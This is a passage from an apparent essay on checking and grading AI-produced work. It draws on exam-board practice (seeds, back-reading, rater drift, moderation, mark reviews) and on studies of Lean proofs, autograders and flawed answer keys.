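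Checking the translation of a problem into a formal statement can become the bottleneck. In early October 2026, OpenAI released solutions to 372 open problems in a single day. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, counted complete Lean proofs for 42% of them, or about 156. Four days after the release, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes a similar dispute over OpenAI's proof for the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. The Lean proof runs to about 230,000 lines, and critics questioned whether its formal statement captures the informal one. For the Riemann hypothesis, the joint statement covered the translation as well as the proof.

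The remaining work is still marking, but instead of reading 230,000 lines, two specialists can independently read just the statement and the definitions it depends on. They should look up each definition in the literature rather than trust the comments beside it. They can also ask for proofs of a few easy consequences and an example that satisfies all the conditions. If a known special case doesn't follow, the translation is probably wrong. An evaluator can avoid most of the problem by writing the formal statement before the test and not letting the AI change it.

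Formal checking in Lean can't always replace referees. The ninth problem in June asked for a "combinatorial interpretation" of certain numbers, meaning a natural set of objects that they count. ProofCouncil, the UCLA system and ChatGPT gave three different interpretations. The referees accepted all three, but judged ProofCouncil's the nicest and found the other two slightly unnatural. Lean can check that a formula gives the right numbers but not whether it explains anything, so a formula that merely restates the question would also pass.

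The third problem asked for which probabilities a certain inequality holds. The human authors had proved it only for probabilities up to 10⁻⁴⁶, and the complete answer is still unknown. ProofCouncil proved the inequality for two families of values, one of them apparently new, and showed that it fails for nearly all probabilities above one-third. All three of its referees passed this as a real contribution. Momus proved the inequality for only the first of those families, by a known argument, and then asserted a false conjecture about the rest. Both of its referees rejected the answer. The referees had to decide how much of an answer was enough, which no formal statement written in advance could have settled.

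### Credit, clarity and importance

A proof assistant's kernel does not check who had an idea first, so it would accept a formal version of ProofCouncil's uncredited adaptation of Schwartz's paper. A referee who knows the literature can recognise borrowed terminology, but even an expert may be unable to tell whether a model copied an argument or rediscovered it. On the first problem, one referee could say only that the UCLA system and ChatGPT had probably drawn on work by Turetsky that neither cited.

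Readers also need to understand a proof before they can use its ideas elsewhere. Alpöge released the proof of the Riemann hypothesis with a short explanatory note and in Lean code that is reportedly 17 million lines long, enough to fill 340,000 pages at 50 lines a page. In June, one of the referees noticed a milder form of this problem, calling a flawless solution a version of the human proof "with the conceptual underpinnings stripped out". Double marking still helps here, because specialists may disagree about how clear a proof is.

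Importance is the hardest of these qualities to mark. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof allowed an outside force to act on the fluid. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* considers this version of the problem much easier and less interesting than the one without a force, for which Alpöge also released a proof in November. Mathematicians who accept both proofs can still value them differently, and a separate score for importance would record that disagreement without casting doubt on either proof.

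Formal checking can also test the referees, because it provides an independent standard of correctness for proofs that doesn't exist for essays. An evaluator could formalise the 17 solutions that passed in June, after making the small corrections the referees requested, and count how many contain an error the referees missed. If none did, probably less than about 16% of the proofs that such a panel passes would be faulty.

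## Checks during marking and the drift of markers

A marker who was accurate on the first day can become too harsh by the third week, and nobody will notice without checks. Exam boards in England rely mainly on seeds, which are hidden pre-marked answers. The main alternative is back-reading, in which a supervisor re-marks some of the answers a marker has finished.

### Choosing seeds and acting on them

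According to Rhead and colleagues, seeds typically make up about 5% of the answers an examiner marks on screen, and the examiner generally doesn't know when one is coming. Sykes, Novaković and colleagues, in Research Matters (2009), describe a system in which every 20th script was a seed. The rate is the same, but an examiner who noticed the pattern could take extra care over those scripts.

A useful seed has a mark that senior examiners can defend from the rubric, but is hard enough that a careless examiner might get it wrong. Rhead and colleagues point out that perfect agreement on a seed may mean only that the student wrote nothing. Seeds that many examiners mark wrongly can be the most informative, because they may expose a misreading that affects live marking too. But the definitive mark may be wrong, so a senior examiner should recheck it before anyone retrains the examiners.

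When an examiner's mark is outside the tolerance, the board may guide the examiner, retrain them or stop them from marking. In the system Sykes and colleagues describe, the team leader could also review the examiner's last 20 scripts and ask the examiner to mark them again. The Center for Assessment's *Understanding and Mitigating Rater Inaccuracies in Educational Assessment Scoring* likewise lists retraining, rescoring and dismissal.

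One miss is weak evidence of a fault. If a question has a tolerance of 2 marks and an examiner's typical error is also 2 marks, about 21% of their seed marks will be outside the tolerance even if they are neither harsh nor lenient on average. If the examiner becomes 2 marks too harsh, this rises only to 41%. With a seed every 20 scripts, the examiner would mark about 40 scripts, on average, before missing a seed. Re-marking the last 20 would leave half of the harsh marks in place.

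The average gap over several seeds is more informative than the number of misses. After ten seeds, the average has a typical error of 0.6 marks, so an examiner who is 2 marks too harsh stands out. The average must keep the plus and minus signs, because an examiner who is 3 marks too high on one seed and 3 too low on the next is inaccurate but not harsh.

### Back-reading by a supervisor

Back-reading needs no stock of pre-marked answers, and it can correct a real student's mark. *Marker effects and examination reliability* (Baird, Hayes and colleagues, 2013) describes its use in two AS-level subjects. The marking software sent some of each examiner's finished answers to the team leader, who re-marked them and could override the examiner's marks.

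The weakness is that the team leader could see the examiner's mark. Vidal Rodeiro's experiment showed that senior examiners repeat a mark far more often when they can see it.

*Rater Accuracy and Training Group Effects in Expert and Supervisor-Based Monitoring Systems* (Baird, Meadows and colleagues, 2017) compared two kinds of check on the same 567 A-level examiners, in 110 teams. Each examiner marked five photocopied scripts for which the principal examiner had set the marks, and sent five live scripts to a supervisor for re-marking. The photocopies worked like seeds, except that the examiners knew about the check. On average, the examiners' marks differed from the principal examiner's by 4.3% of the available marks and from their supervisors' by 3.2%. The second figure may be lower partly because the examiners chose which live scripts to send.

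Within teams, examiners' accuracy on the two checks also correlated at only 0.60. The supervisors' checks showed larger differences between members of the same team than the photocopies did, but smaller differences between teams. Baird, Meadows and colleagues think that discussion at the training meetings gave each team its own marking culture. Giving every team the same seeds can reveal habits that a supervisor who shares them would struggle to notice.

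Hiding the first mark from the second examiner removes the most obvious bias. Some boards already do this for long answers, by having two examiners independently mark a random sample. Rhead and colleagues write that one board might then give the student the senior examiner's mark, while another might give the higher of the two marks if they are close enough. Giving the higher mark favours students whose answers are in the sample, and people who used the same rule to evaluate AI outputs would inflate the scores of the outputs they checked.

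### What can change over time

Wolfe, Myford and colleagues (2007), in *Monitoring Reader Performance and DRIFT*, studied markers of essays for the Advanced Placement exam in English literature, which American school students take. Wolfe and colleagues distinguish three kinds of rater drift. Each would look different in a marker who scores AI-written reports out of 10:

- **Severity:** the marker starts to give every report one mark less. The ranking stays the same, and adding a mark to the later scores repairs the damage.
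- **Accuracy:** the marks scatter more widely around the right ones, some too high and some too low. No correction can fix this, so someone has to mark the reports again.
- **Use of the scale:** the marker stops giving very high or very low marks and puts almost everything between 4 and 7. Weak reports gain and strong ones lose, even if the average stays the same.

Park (2011), in *Rater Drift in Constructed Response Scoring via Latent Class Signal Detection Theory*, simulated markers who changed from one exam session to the next. Changes in severity had little effect on whether answers were put in the right category, while changes in how well markers told good answers from bad ones mattered more. But Park sorted the answers with a statistical model that estimates each marker's severity, which probably explains part of this result. Most evaluators use raw marks, which are not adjusted for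 changes in a marker's severity.

Sequence effects come instead from the піece of work the marker has just read. A mediocre report may look poor after a brilliant one and respectable after a hopeless one. A marker may also avoid giving very different marks in a row, which pulls the second mark towards the first. Sequence effects add noise but no trend when the reports come in random order, but they can distort the comparison between two models if a marker reads the strong model's reports straight after the weak model's. An evaluator can measure the effect by placing the same report after a strong one for half the markers and after a weak one for the rest.

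METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) tested for a related effect, whether reviewers become pickier after seeing several solutions to the same problem. Four maintainers, the people who decide which changes go into an open-source program, reviewed 296 patches (proposed code changes) by AI models and 47 by humans. METR sent the patches out in waves, with at most one patch per problem in each wave. It found no sign that maintainers became pickier in later waves. After METR adjusted for the model and the problem, the acceptance rate rose by 1.6 percentage points per wave, with a standard error of 3.7.

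The standard error is so large, though, that the result doesn't rule out much. Five models and a human had tackled the problems, so a problem could come up six times. The estimate is compatible with anything from a 28-point fall to a 44-point rise between the first wave and the sixth. It is also an average, so one maintainer could have become stricter while another became more lenient. METR also didn't test whether the quality of one patch affected the verdict on the next.

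### Measuring severity with the Rasch model

If a marker's scores fall, the marker may have become harsher or the work may have got worse. The many-facet Rasch model can separate these explanations when markers have some work in common. With a term for time, it is:

ln(P_k / P_(k−1)) = Q − D − S_t − F_k

P_k is the probability that the marker chooses score k, and P_(k−1) is the probability of the score below it. Q is the quality of the work, D the difficulty of the rubric item, S_t the marker's severity at time t, and F_k the difficulty of the step from one score to the next. The left side is the logarithm of the odds of getting the higher score, so raising severity by 1 divides those odds by about 2.7.

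Suppose a marker gets 30 seeds a week, all on the same item and about equally good, and gives each either 2 or 3 out of 4. Q, D and F_3 then stay the same, so apart from chance, only the marker's severity can change the odds of a 3 rather than a 2.

| Week | Scores of 3 | Scores of 2 | Odds of a 3 | Log-odds | Severity compared with week 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 10 | 2.00 | 0.69 | 0 |
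| 2 | 18 | 12 | 1.50 | 0.41 | 0.29 |
| 3 | 15 | 15 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.69 |
| 4 | 12 | 18 | 0.67 | −0.41 | 1.10 |

By week 4, the odds of the marker giving a 3 rather than a 2 are a third of what they were in week 1. The seeds' average score has fallen by only 0.27, from 2.67 to 2.40, but the effect on other work depends on how close that work is to the borderline. A report good enough to have odds of 20 to 1 in favour of a 3 in week 1 still has odds of nearly 7 to 1 in week 4.

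The rise of 1.10 has a standard error of about 0.54, so it is barely too large to attribute to chance. If seeds make up 5% of the work, 30 seeds a week requires 600 pieces of work a week. An evaluator with a few dozen long reports can't track a marker's severity from week to week this way.

In practice the model estimates all its terms at once, from live marks as well as seeds. To link the markers, it needs some work that several of them have scored. Wolfe and colleagues tested whether common benchmark essays could strengthen that link. Without seeds or other fixed points, the model can't distinguish between all the markers becoming harsher together and the work becoming worse.

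The model also assumes that a marker is equally harsh on all kinds of work. Baird, Hayes and colleagues fitted it to marks from geography and psychology exams and found that some markers were much harsher than others. But the model fitted badly for an unusually high proportion of students, probably because some markers were harsh only on particular questions or answers. The physics instructors who agreed about complete solutions but not half-right ones would break the same assumption.

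### How much examiners drift

The main studies, several of which Baird, Hayes and colleagues summarise, disagree about whether markers become harsher over time. In Congdon and McQueen's study (2000), ten markers scored the writing of 8,285 primary school pupils over a week. Nine became harsher and one became more lenient. If each direction were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would happen about 2% of the time. Pinot de Moira and colleagues (2002) found that 78 markers of English writing were also slightly harsher at the end of several weeks than at the start.

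Two later studies found no such general trend. *Monitoring Rater Performance Over Time* (Myford and Wolfe, 2009) analysed the 2002 Advanced Placement exam in English literature, for which 101 markers had scored 28 check essays. A small proportion of the markers changed significantly in severity, some becoming harsher and others more lenient, usually on a single check rather than steadily. Some changed in accuracy, and others in their use of the scale. *Rater effects on essay scoring* (Leckie and Baird, 2011) studied England's national curriculum tests and found no overall movement towards harsher or more lenient marking, but individual markers' severity fluctuated a lot. Baird, Hayes and colleagues found no drift during the marking period in their geography and psychology data.

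Drift can even make marking more accurate. *Changes in the severity of marking*, a 2009 report from the University of Bristol, examined checks on markers of a national English writing test. On the shorter of two tasks, new markers started 0.9 of a mark too harsh and had become half a mark more lenient by the fifth check. Experienced markers started 0.4 of a mark too harsh and became a quarter of a mark more lenient. However, the markers knew which work was part of the check and that they could lose their jobs, so their ordinary marking may have changed differently.

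These results conflict less than they seem to, because average severity can stay the same while individual markers change. With hundreds of examiners, harsh and lenient changes largely cancel out. An AI evaluator with three markers can't count on that, and should look at each marker separately. A marker who became harsher last week may not keep getting harsher. *Leniency of Raters across Time-Points* shows results for five raters from a 2012 paper by Hung and Wang. Their severity followed no predictable pattern over time, although the same rater was always the harshest.

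### Does feedback reduce drift or cause overcorrection?

English exam boards traditionally gave examiners feedback only once or twice, at the start of marking. One reason was scaling, in which the board adds marks to all the scripts of a consistently harsh examiner or subtracts them from those of a lenient one. Scaling goes wrong if feedback changes how harshly an examiner marks partway through. The boards also feared that examiners who heard they were too harsh would become too lenient. Attali (2020), in *Effect of Immediate Elaborated Feedback on Rater Accuracy*, argues for frequent feedback because people generally need it to learn a skill. Attali says markers rarely get immediate feedback because it takes so much effort to prepare, and proposes that a system automatically choose some answers to serve as feedback.

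Sykes and colleagues cite three studies as evidence that repeated feedback can make markers swing between harsh and lenient. One of them, *Real-time feedback on rater drift in constructed-response items* (Hoskens and Wilson, 2001), followed markers of an American high school exam over five periods. Hoskens and Wilson report that severity drifted towards the mean, which sounds more like an improvement than an overcorrection. Some of this drift may be chance, since markers who look extreme in one period tend to look less extreme in the next. Hoskens and Wilson also planned to compare markers who got feedback with a control group. The comparison failed, and they believe the cause was contamination among the table leaders who passed on the feedback. Without that comparison, the study can't show whether feedback caused the change in severity.

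Sykes and colleagues ran their own experiment with 33 experienced GCSE English examiners. Each examiner marked five batches of 20 answers, one batch a day, on a question worth up to 30 marks. All received feedback by email after the second batch, and half the groups received it again after the third and fourth. The feedback compared examiners' marks either with the reference marks or with their own usual severity.

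| Batch | Average error, in marks | Feedback just before the batch |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.55 | None |
| 2 | 2.43 | None |
| 3 | 2.02 | All four groups |
| 4 | 1.75 | Two groups |
| 5 | 1.88 | Two groups |

The groups that received more feedback did no better than the others, and the type of feedback made no difference. Sykes and colleagues conclude that the first round of feedback worked and that repeating it added nothing. The second conclusion is better supported, because every group received the first round and practice could therefore explain the improvement from 2.43 to 2.02. The groups without further feedback also kept improving in batch 4, as they would if practice were helping.

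The experiment couldn't detect overcorrection because Sykes and colleagues ignored the direction of the errors. An examiner who went from 2 marks too harsh to 2 marks too lenient would have had the same average error throughout.

A simple calculation suggests that feedback can make marking less accurate when markers react to every seed. Suppose a marker is neither harsh nor lenient but has a typical error of 2 marks. If the marker learns the error after each seed and shifts the next marks by the same amount in the other direction, the typical error rises to 2.8 marks, because the original error was only chance and the shift adds a new one. If the marker shifts only after a batch of five seeds, and by their average error, the typical error is 2.2 marks.

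Correcting a marker who really is 3 marks too harsh is worthwhile after even one seed, because the correction removes more error than it introduces. With this much noise, the break-even point is a harshness of 2 marks after one seed and about 0.9 after five. Feedback should therefore wait for several seeds unless the marker has made an identifiable mistake, such as misreading a line of the rubric. In that case, the evaluator should explain the mistake instead of telling the marker to be more generous.

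### Rising expectations and familiar styles

Markers of AI work have reasons to drift that examiners don't. Models improve quickly, and a report that impressed a marker in January may seem ordinary in June. If the marker's standard rises as fast as the models improve, the scores will stay flat and hide the progress. The other markers are reading work from the same new models, so they may raise their standards together and still agree with one another. METR notes a similar risk for software, where maintainers' standards may shift as AI agents write and review more of the code.

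A marker also gets to know a model's style. After 30 proofs from the same system, a referee may have learned that the phrase "standard arguments" often hides a gap, and look there first. The referee is now more accurate, but the thirtieth proof gets a lower score than the first for the same fault. To be fair, the referee should go back to the early proofs. Familiarity can also make markers less accurate. Someone who has read the same list of caveats 30 times may skip the next list and miss an important caveat in it.

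Hiding the models' names doesn't fully prevent this. METR hid who wrote each patch, but acknowledges that the maintainers might have recognised AI code by its typical mistakes and style. Shuffling the outputs, the remedy for criteria drift, also helps here.

### Checks without a definitive mark

Setting a definitive mark is harder for a research proposal than for a school essay, and a panel of experts may be too expensive or may disagree. An evaluator can still check for drift using work that has no definitive mark, as long as something else is known about it.

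METR's 47 human patches are an example of known-good human work. The projects had already accepted all of them, yet METR's maintainers accepted only 68%. The maintainers weren't necessarily wrong about the other 32%. They were working without some of their usual automatic checks, and another maintainer may have made the original decision. On average they rated the human patches as 90% of the way to acceptable, so many of the rejections were probably over small matters.

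METR divided each AI model's acceptance rate by the 68%, so a model whose patches the maintainers accepted 34% of the time got an adjusted score of 50%. After this adjustment, about half of the patches that passed the automatic tests would not have been good enough for the maintainers. All of these patches came from 2024 and 2025 models.

The acceptance rate of human patches can also correct for rising expectations. Suppose that in a later round the maintainers accept only 51% of the human patches and 34% of the patches from a newer model. The raw acceptance rate for AI patches is still 34%, as in the first round, but the adjusted score has risen from 50% to 67%. This correction works only if the stricter standard affects human and AI work about equally and there is enough human work to compare against. With 47 human patches, their true acceptance rate could plausibly be between 55% and 81%,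 and METR's error bars don't include this uncertainty.

Checking individual maintainers for drift would take far more patches. With 47 patches split among four maintainers, each reviews about six in the first half of the review period and six in the second. A maintainer's acceptance rate would have to fall from 68% to about 15% before chance became an unlikely explanation. Scoring how close each patch is to acceptable would show a change sooner than yes-or-no verdicts, because scores also record near misses.

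Outputs with planted flaws are better for checking attention. The evaluator takes a sound clinical summary and changes a dose, or takes a good study design and removes the control group. Some markers get the altered version and others get the original. The evaluator doesn't need to know the right total for either version, because the altered one should score lower. If markers catch eight of ten flaws early in the marking and only three of ten equally obvious ones later, they have probably stopped reading carefully. Comparing how many marks they take off for the same kind of flaw early and late also shows whether they have become harsher.

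Invented flaws may be easier to spot than the ones models produce. A more realistic check would reuse AI errors that specialists have confirmed, such as the one in the June proof, which ignored exceptions of probability zero.

The evaluator can also give a marker an output they scored a month ago, without telling them it is a repeat. A lower score the second time suggests the marker has become more severe, whatever the right score is. This works for short chatbot replies, but a marker who spent two days on a paper will remember it.

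For long work, two markers can each score ten reports in the first week and each other's ten in the last week. Every report then has an early score and a late one. Each marker gives half of the early scores and half of the late ones, so a constant difference in severity between them cancels out. If the late scores are lower on average, the markers have become harsher. With 20 reports and a typical error of 2 marks per score, the average difference between early and late scores has a standard error of about 0.6, so the swap would reveal a shared shift of 2 marks but could easily miss one of half a mark. It would also miss equal and opposite changes in the two markers, which repeated short outputs or a few seeds could reveal.

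## Moderating samples and reviewing disputed marks

An exam board can hide seeds among the answers its own examiners mark, but not in the coursework that teachers mark in thousands of schools, so it relies on moderation for coursework. Teachers mark all their students' work with the board's rubric, and the school sends the board a sample. A moderator, usually an experienced examiner, re-marks the sample. If the gaps between the two sets of marks are within the tolerance, the school's marks stand. If the gaps are larger but consistent, the board adjusts the marks of every student at the school, including those whose work the moderator never saw. If the gaps are large and inconsistent, someone has to re-mark all the work.

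Suppose the coursework is worth 50 marks and the tolerance is 3 marks. Three schools each send six pieces of work and, to keep the example simple, the moderator gives the same six marks at each school.

| Moderator's mark | School A | School B | School C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 44 | 47 | 36 |
| 36 | 37 | 40 | 43 |
| 31 | 31 | 36 | 26 |
| 27 | 29 | 33 | 33 |
| 20 | 21 | 25 | 16 |
| 14 | 14 | 19 | 22 |
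| **Average gap** | +1 | +5 | +1 |

School A is slightly generous, but no gap exceeds 3, so its marks stand. School B is about 5 marks too generous on everything. If the board subtracts 5 from every mark at School B, no gap in the sample exceeds 1. The sample has to include strong, middling and weak work, because a school that is generous only to its weaker students needs a different adjustment.

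School C's marks range from 6 too low to 8 too high, but a board that looked only at averages would pass it because its average gap is the same as School A's. Subtracting 1 from every mark would hardly help. The teachers also ranked the students in the wrong order, which no uniform adjustment can fix, so the work needs to be marked again.

The tolerance lets a school that is 3 marks too generous throughout keep all 3, while School B loses all 5. Schools under pressure to improve their results therefore have a reason to mark as generously as the tolerance allows.

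### GCSE English in 2012

Many schools in England were under this kind of pressure in GCSE English, which counted heavily in how the government judged them. Ofqual's *GCSE English 2012* (2012) describes a new version of the qualification in which controlled assessment, which students did under supervision and teachers marked, made up 60% of the total. Coursework had made up 40% of the old version. Students could also take different parts at different times. At the boards for which Ofqual analysed this, nearly half of the students sat a written paper early and handed in controlled assessment in June 2012. Their teachers already knew the exam marks, so they could work out how many more marks each student needed for a grade C.

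The calculation depended on the grade boundaries, and many teachers assumed that the January boundaries would still apply in June. The exam boards had warned that boundaries could change, but Ofqual compares this warning to a pre-flight safety demonstration, which hardly anyone listens to because the possibility it describes is so remote.

Ofqual plotted the marks for English language at AQA, the largest board, and found spikes comfortably above the totals needed for particular grades at January's boundaries. Ofqual points to a similar pattern in a reading test for six-year-olds that same year. Teachers knew the pass mark was 32, and they gave more than 40,000 children exactly 32 but fewer than 10,000 children 31.

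Moderation did little to stop this. The tolerance was 6%, and most schools had no marks adjusted. A school that over-marked all its controlled assessment by 6% would have added 3.6% to its students' totals. If each grade was 10% wide and students were spread evenly across it, that would have moved 36% of them up a grade. Generous marking adds up across the country, whereas honest differences between teachers and moderators tend to cancel out. Public Sector Executive (2012) quotes the explanation that if enough teachers mark up to the limit, "overall it has a national effect". Moderators also checked each part of the qualification separately, so they couldn't see that students' totals were clustering above the grade boundaries. For speaking and listening, the boards trained teachers but did not moderate their marks.

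In June the examiners who set the grade boundaries thought teachers had marked much of the work too generously, so they raised the boundaries to compensate. National results stayed close to those of 2011. However, the higher boundaries applied to everyone, so they also penalized students whose teachers had marked accurately.

Schools were furious. According to a news story archived by News Sniffer, the head teachers' leader Brian Lightman said that moderators had judged many schools' marking "exemplary", but that the grades had then come out lower. "If schools can't trust feedback from moderators, what can they trust?" he asked. In CFEY's *Cries from the classroom* (2012), an English teacher describes a department that spent hours comparing its marks with the board's sample work, and AQA did not adjust the department's marks.

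Lightman's criticism of the feedback had some merit. Ofqual accepts that some moderators saw signs of over-marking within the tolerance but were too supportive to tell the school plainly. Some schools also took approval of their marks as approval of the grades they had predicted. But "within tolerance" only means the board has no reason to intervene, so a school can mark every piece of work generously and still pass moderation.

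The amount of over-marking is harder to establish. Ofqual notes that the average mark for the same piece of work was higher in June than in January, but the June students may have had more time to learn. The spikes are stronger evidence that teachers were aiming at particular totals, but teachers could have done that without over-marking. The teacher's department at CFEY gave students who had underperformed one more attempt, with a new title, which one board's examiners described as perfectly acceptable. If students who miss a target try again and those who reach it stop, marks will gather above the target even when every piece is marked by the same standard. Ofqual acknowledges that the boundaries may have influenced teaching as well as marking.

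Ofqual refused to bring back January's grade boundaries. It calculated that, with those boundaries, 85% of the students who sat AQA's most popular written paper in January and submitted controlled assessment in June would have received a grade C. Ofqual compared this with 64% in the new qualifications and 65% the year before. It is unclear whether the 64% refers to the same group of students, but a rise of about 20 percentage points in one year would be hard to believe either way.

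For the following year, Ofqual told the boards to tighten moderation and to issue no grades for January's work until they had marked June's. Delaying the grades is probably more useful, because it leaves teachers with no recent grade boundary to aim at. A tighter tolerance gives teachers less room to mark generously, but it also catches more schools that honestly disagree with the moderator.

### When the reviewer can see the mark

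After results come out, a school can ask the exam board to review a student's marks. The reviewer sees the original mark and may change it only to correct an error, such as an unread page, an addition mistake or a mark that no reasonable examiner could have given under the rubric. If an essay received 14 and the reviewer would have given it 16, but both marks are defensible, the 14 stands. Otherwise, schools with enough money could keep buying second opinions for students who had just missed a grade.

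The rule requires reviewers to decide, with the original mark in view, whether it is an error or a difference of opinion. Ofqual's research suggests that seeing the mark influences their judgement. In its study of hard-to-mark answers, examiners stayed close to the original mark when they could see it, and their marks varied more when they worked from clean copies.

Reviewers may stay close to the original mark because of anchoring, the tendency to stay near a number one has already seen. They may also be following instructions to leave defensible marks alone. Vidal Rodeiro's comparison of clean and marked copies is better evidence that the first examiner's marking influences the second, though the first examiner's comments may have pointed out something real that the second would have missed.

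Reviewers could mark a clean copy before they see the original mark, then look for why the two marks differ. If they find an error, such as an unread page, they correct the original mark. If they find only a difference of opinion, they leave it. This keeps the rule that only errors change a mark, but gives reviewers their own mark to compare with the original. It takes longer than checking a marked script, which matters to a board with hundreds of thousands of reviews but much less to someone with thirty disputed AI reports.

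### What reviews changed in 2025

The latest figures, for summer 2025, are in Ofqual's *Reviews of marking and moderation for GCSE, AS and A level* (2025).

| | GCSE | AS and A level |
|---|---|---|
| Grades awarded | 5,661,970 | 864,810 |
| Grades challenged | 243,150 (4.3%) | 58,830 (6.8%) |
| Grades changed | 58,725 (1.0%) | 14,150 (1.6%) |
| Changed, as a share of those challenged | 24.2% | 24.1% |
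| Reviewed marks that stayed the same | 62.7% | 55.7% |

Reviews lowered only about 230 GCSE grades and raised 58,500, even though 30% of the changes to GCSE marks were reductions. The main reason is probably how schools choose which marks to challenge. They most often challenged a grade 3, just below the 4 that students need for many courses and jobs. A student one mark short of a 4 moves up if the reviewer adds a mark, but usually keeps the 3 if the reviewer takes one off. On average, GCSE reviews added about 0.4 of a mark, counting every change of 5 or more as 5. Schools seldom challenge marks that look too high, so this average doesn't measure how harsh examiners are in general.

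The share of reviews that change a mark is also a poor measure of how well a paper was marked. Reviewers changed the mark in 76% of reviews of one AQA GCSE economics paper and 11% of reviews of one AQA history paper. History examiners often disagree, as Ofqual's figures for seeds showed, but a reviewer may regard most of their disagreements as legitimate and leave the mark unchanged. Each paper had fewer than 250 reviews, so chance may also have contributed to the difference, as may the schools' choice of scripts.

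Schools can also challenge the result of moderation, and the board then looks again at the original sample. In 2025 there were only 600 such reviews at GCSE, but each could affect a whole group of students, because a mistake in a moderation correction affects everyone it is applied to. The reviews covered 14,910 grades and changed 2,740 of them.

### Treating the autograder as a school

Moderation suits autograders well. An autograder can mark thousands of outputs in an afternoon, and specialists can re-mark a sample. If the two sets of marks are close, the autograder's marks stand. If the autograder's marks are consistently too high, the evaluator subtracts the average difference. If its errors are erratic, the evaluator needs human markers or a better autograder.

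Each AI model should count as a separate school, because an autograder may mark one model's style too high and not another's. Suppose it gives model X an average of 15 out of 20 and model Y an average of 14. Specialists re-mark 30 outputs from each and find that the autograder's marks average 3 too high for X and 0.5 too high for Y. The corrected averages are 12 for X and 13.5 for Y, so Y now ranks higher. If the evaluator had pooled all 60 outputs and subtracted the same amount from both models, X would still have ranked higher. If the gaps between the autograder's and the specialists' marks have a standard deviation of 2.5 for each model, the difference between the two corrections has a standard error of about 0.65 marks. The reversal is therefore probably real, but 30 outputs per model would be too few to rank two models with closer corrected averages.

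The specialists should mark blind. They also make errors, which the tolerance should allow for. If the specialist and the autograder each have a typical error of 2 marks and neither is biased, 29% of the gaps between their marks will exceed 3 marks. The evaluator can have two specialists mark part of the sample to find out how much specialists usually differ. An autograder that differs from a specialist no more than another specialist does is marking about as well as anyone could reasonably expect, provided its marks and the specialist's have nearly the same average.

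Letting a developer submit the best of several outputs closely parallels the retries in GCSE English. The safety plan that deserved 11, with a pass mark of 12, had a 31% chance of passing with one marker. If an autograder is as accurate as that marker and the developer can submit the highest-marked of five such plans, that plan has an 84% chance of passing. An autograder that is fair on average may still over-mark the outputs the developer chooses to submit. Moderators should therefore sample from the submitted outputs, not from everything the model wrote.

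*Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, compared five ways of building an autograder, using five language models and four sets of expert-marked work. The simplest method, giving the model a single rubric and asking for a score, did best. It reduced the average gap from the experts' scores by 9 to 25 percentage points of the scale. In several cases it was at least as accurate as non-expert human markers, at less than a thousandth of the cost. Breaking the judgement into separate criteria consistently did worse.

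On a 20-mark scale, the improvement is between 1.8 and 5 marks, but this is how much the error fell, not how much remains. The measure also ignores whether marks are too high or too low, so it can't distinguish an autograder like School B, whose marks the evaluator could correct by subtraction, from one like School C. Dev and colleagues recommend using autograders to replace or supplement non-expert markers. Since they used expert marks as the standard, their results give no reason to do without expert moderators.

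### Experts who approve a mark they would not have given

An expert who checks an autograder's marks may accept nearly all of them without agreeing with them. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (Patel, Hosanagar and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 615 questions from business-school cases, such as whether a hospital should promote a brilliant doctor who works badly with others. One AI model turned each instructor's published solution into a checklist, and another used the checklist to mark the answers.

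Three people with experience of marking business-school work then tested the system. They wrote their own rubric and marked an answer with it before seeing the automatic rubric and score, which they then judged and compared with their own. On ten answers that all three had marked, their rubrics differed and their scores often did too. The correlation between automatic and human scores was 0.54. Yet they rated every automatic rubric, and 96% of the automatic scores, acceptable or mainly acceptable. In 74% of cases they preferred the automatic score to their own or considered it just as good.

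Anchoring can't explain the 0.54, because the markers had fixed their own scores before they saw the automatic ones. It might partly explain why they approved the automatic scores, since it is easy to find reasons for a tidy checklist and a definite score after seeing them. The markers were probably somewhat protected because they had already committed to a different score, so people who see the autograder's score first may be even more inclined to approve it.

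Markers could also have good reasons to approve the automatic rubrics. A marker who values originality can accept that a rubric based on practicality is fair, much as a reviewer leaves a mark of 14 unchanged if it is defensible. The automatic rubrics came from the instructors' solutions, which may have contained points the markers had overlooked. And "mainly acceptable" is a low standard. With ten answers and three markers, each percentage is based on at most 30 judgements.

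An experiment could distinguish between these explanations. The evaluator would tell all the markers that some scores might be altered, then show half of them the real automatic score and the other half a score moved by 3 points out of 10. If markers approved the altered scores almost as often as the real ones, their approval would be weak evidence that the autograder was accurate. Someone could test the rubrics in the same way by swapping an essential item for a trivial one.

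Blind scores are therefore better evidence of accuracy, and approval mainly helps to find marks that nobody can defend. Patel and colleagues also had three AI judges mark the same answers. All three ranked the models in the same order overall, but they agreed on the order for only 35% of individual questions. An autograder can be reliable enough to compare averages over 615 questions but too erratic to settle a dispute about one answer.

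### When the answer key is wrong

Reviews usually assume that the marker may be wrong but the rubric or answer key is right. That assumption is becoming less safe with strong AI models. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 unpublished theoretical physics problems collected from specialists. Each has a numerical answer that is hard to guess, so a program can mark it. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 49 right when it could search the web.

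Astra's first score was lower. Several of its answers did not match the key, but when the researchers consulted the specialists, they found subtle errors in the specialists' own solutions. In each case, the corrected solution agreed with Astra. An analysis after the final runs showed that two other problems had not fully specified their conventions, so the researchers widened the key to accept the models' different choices.

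The specialists don't have to trust Astra's authority to accept these corrections, because they could redo the calculation and find their own mistake. But if a developer disputes the rubric for a research proposal, there may be no calculation that can settle the dispute.

An answer that matches the key is also less likely to be wrong when it is a long number that the model and the specialist worked out separately. But both can make the same mistake. One problem asked for a calculation in a four-dimensional spacetime, and two of the weaker models copied formulas from a paper about five dimensions. If the specialist had done the same, those two models would have matched the key, and the models with the right answer would have failed.

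### The trouble with reviewing only failures

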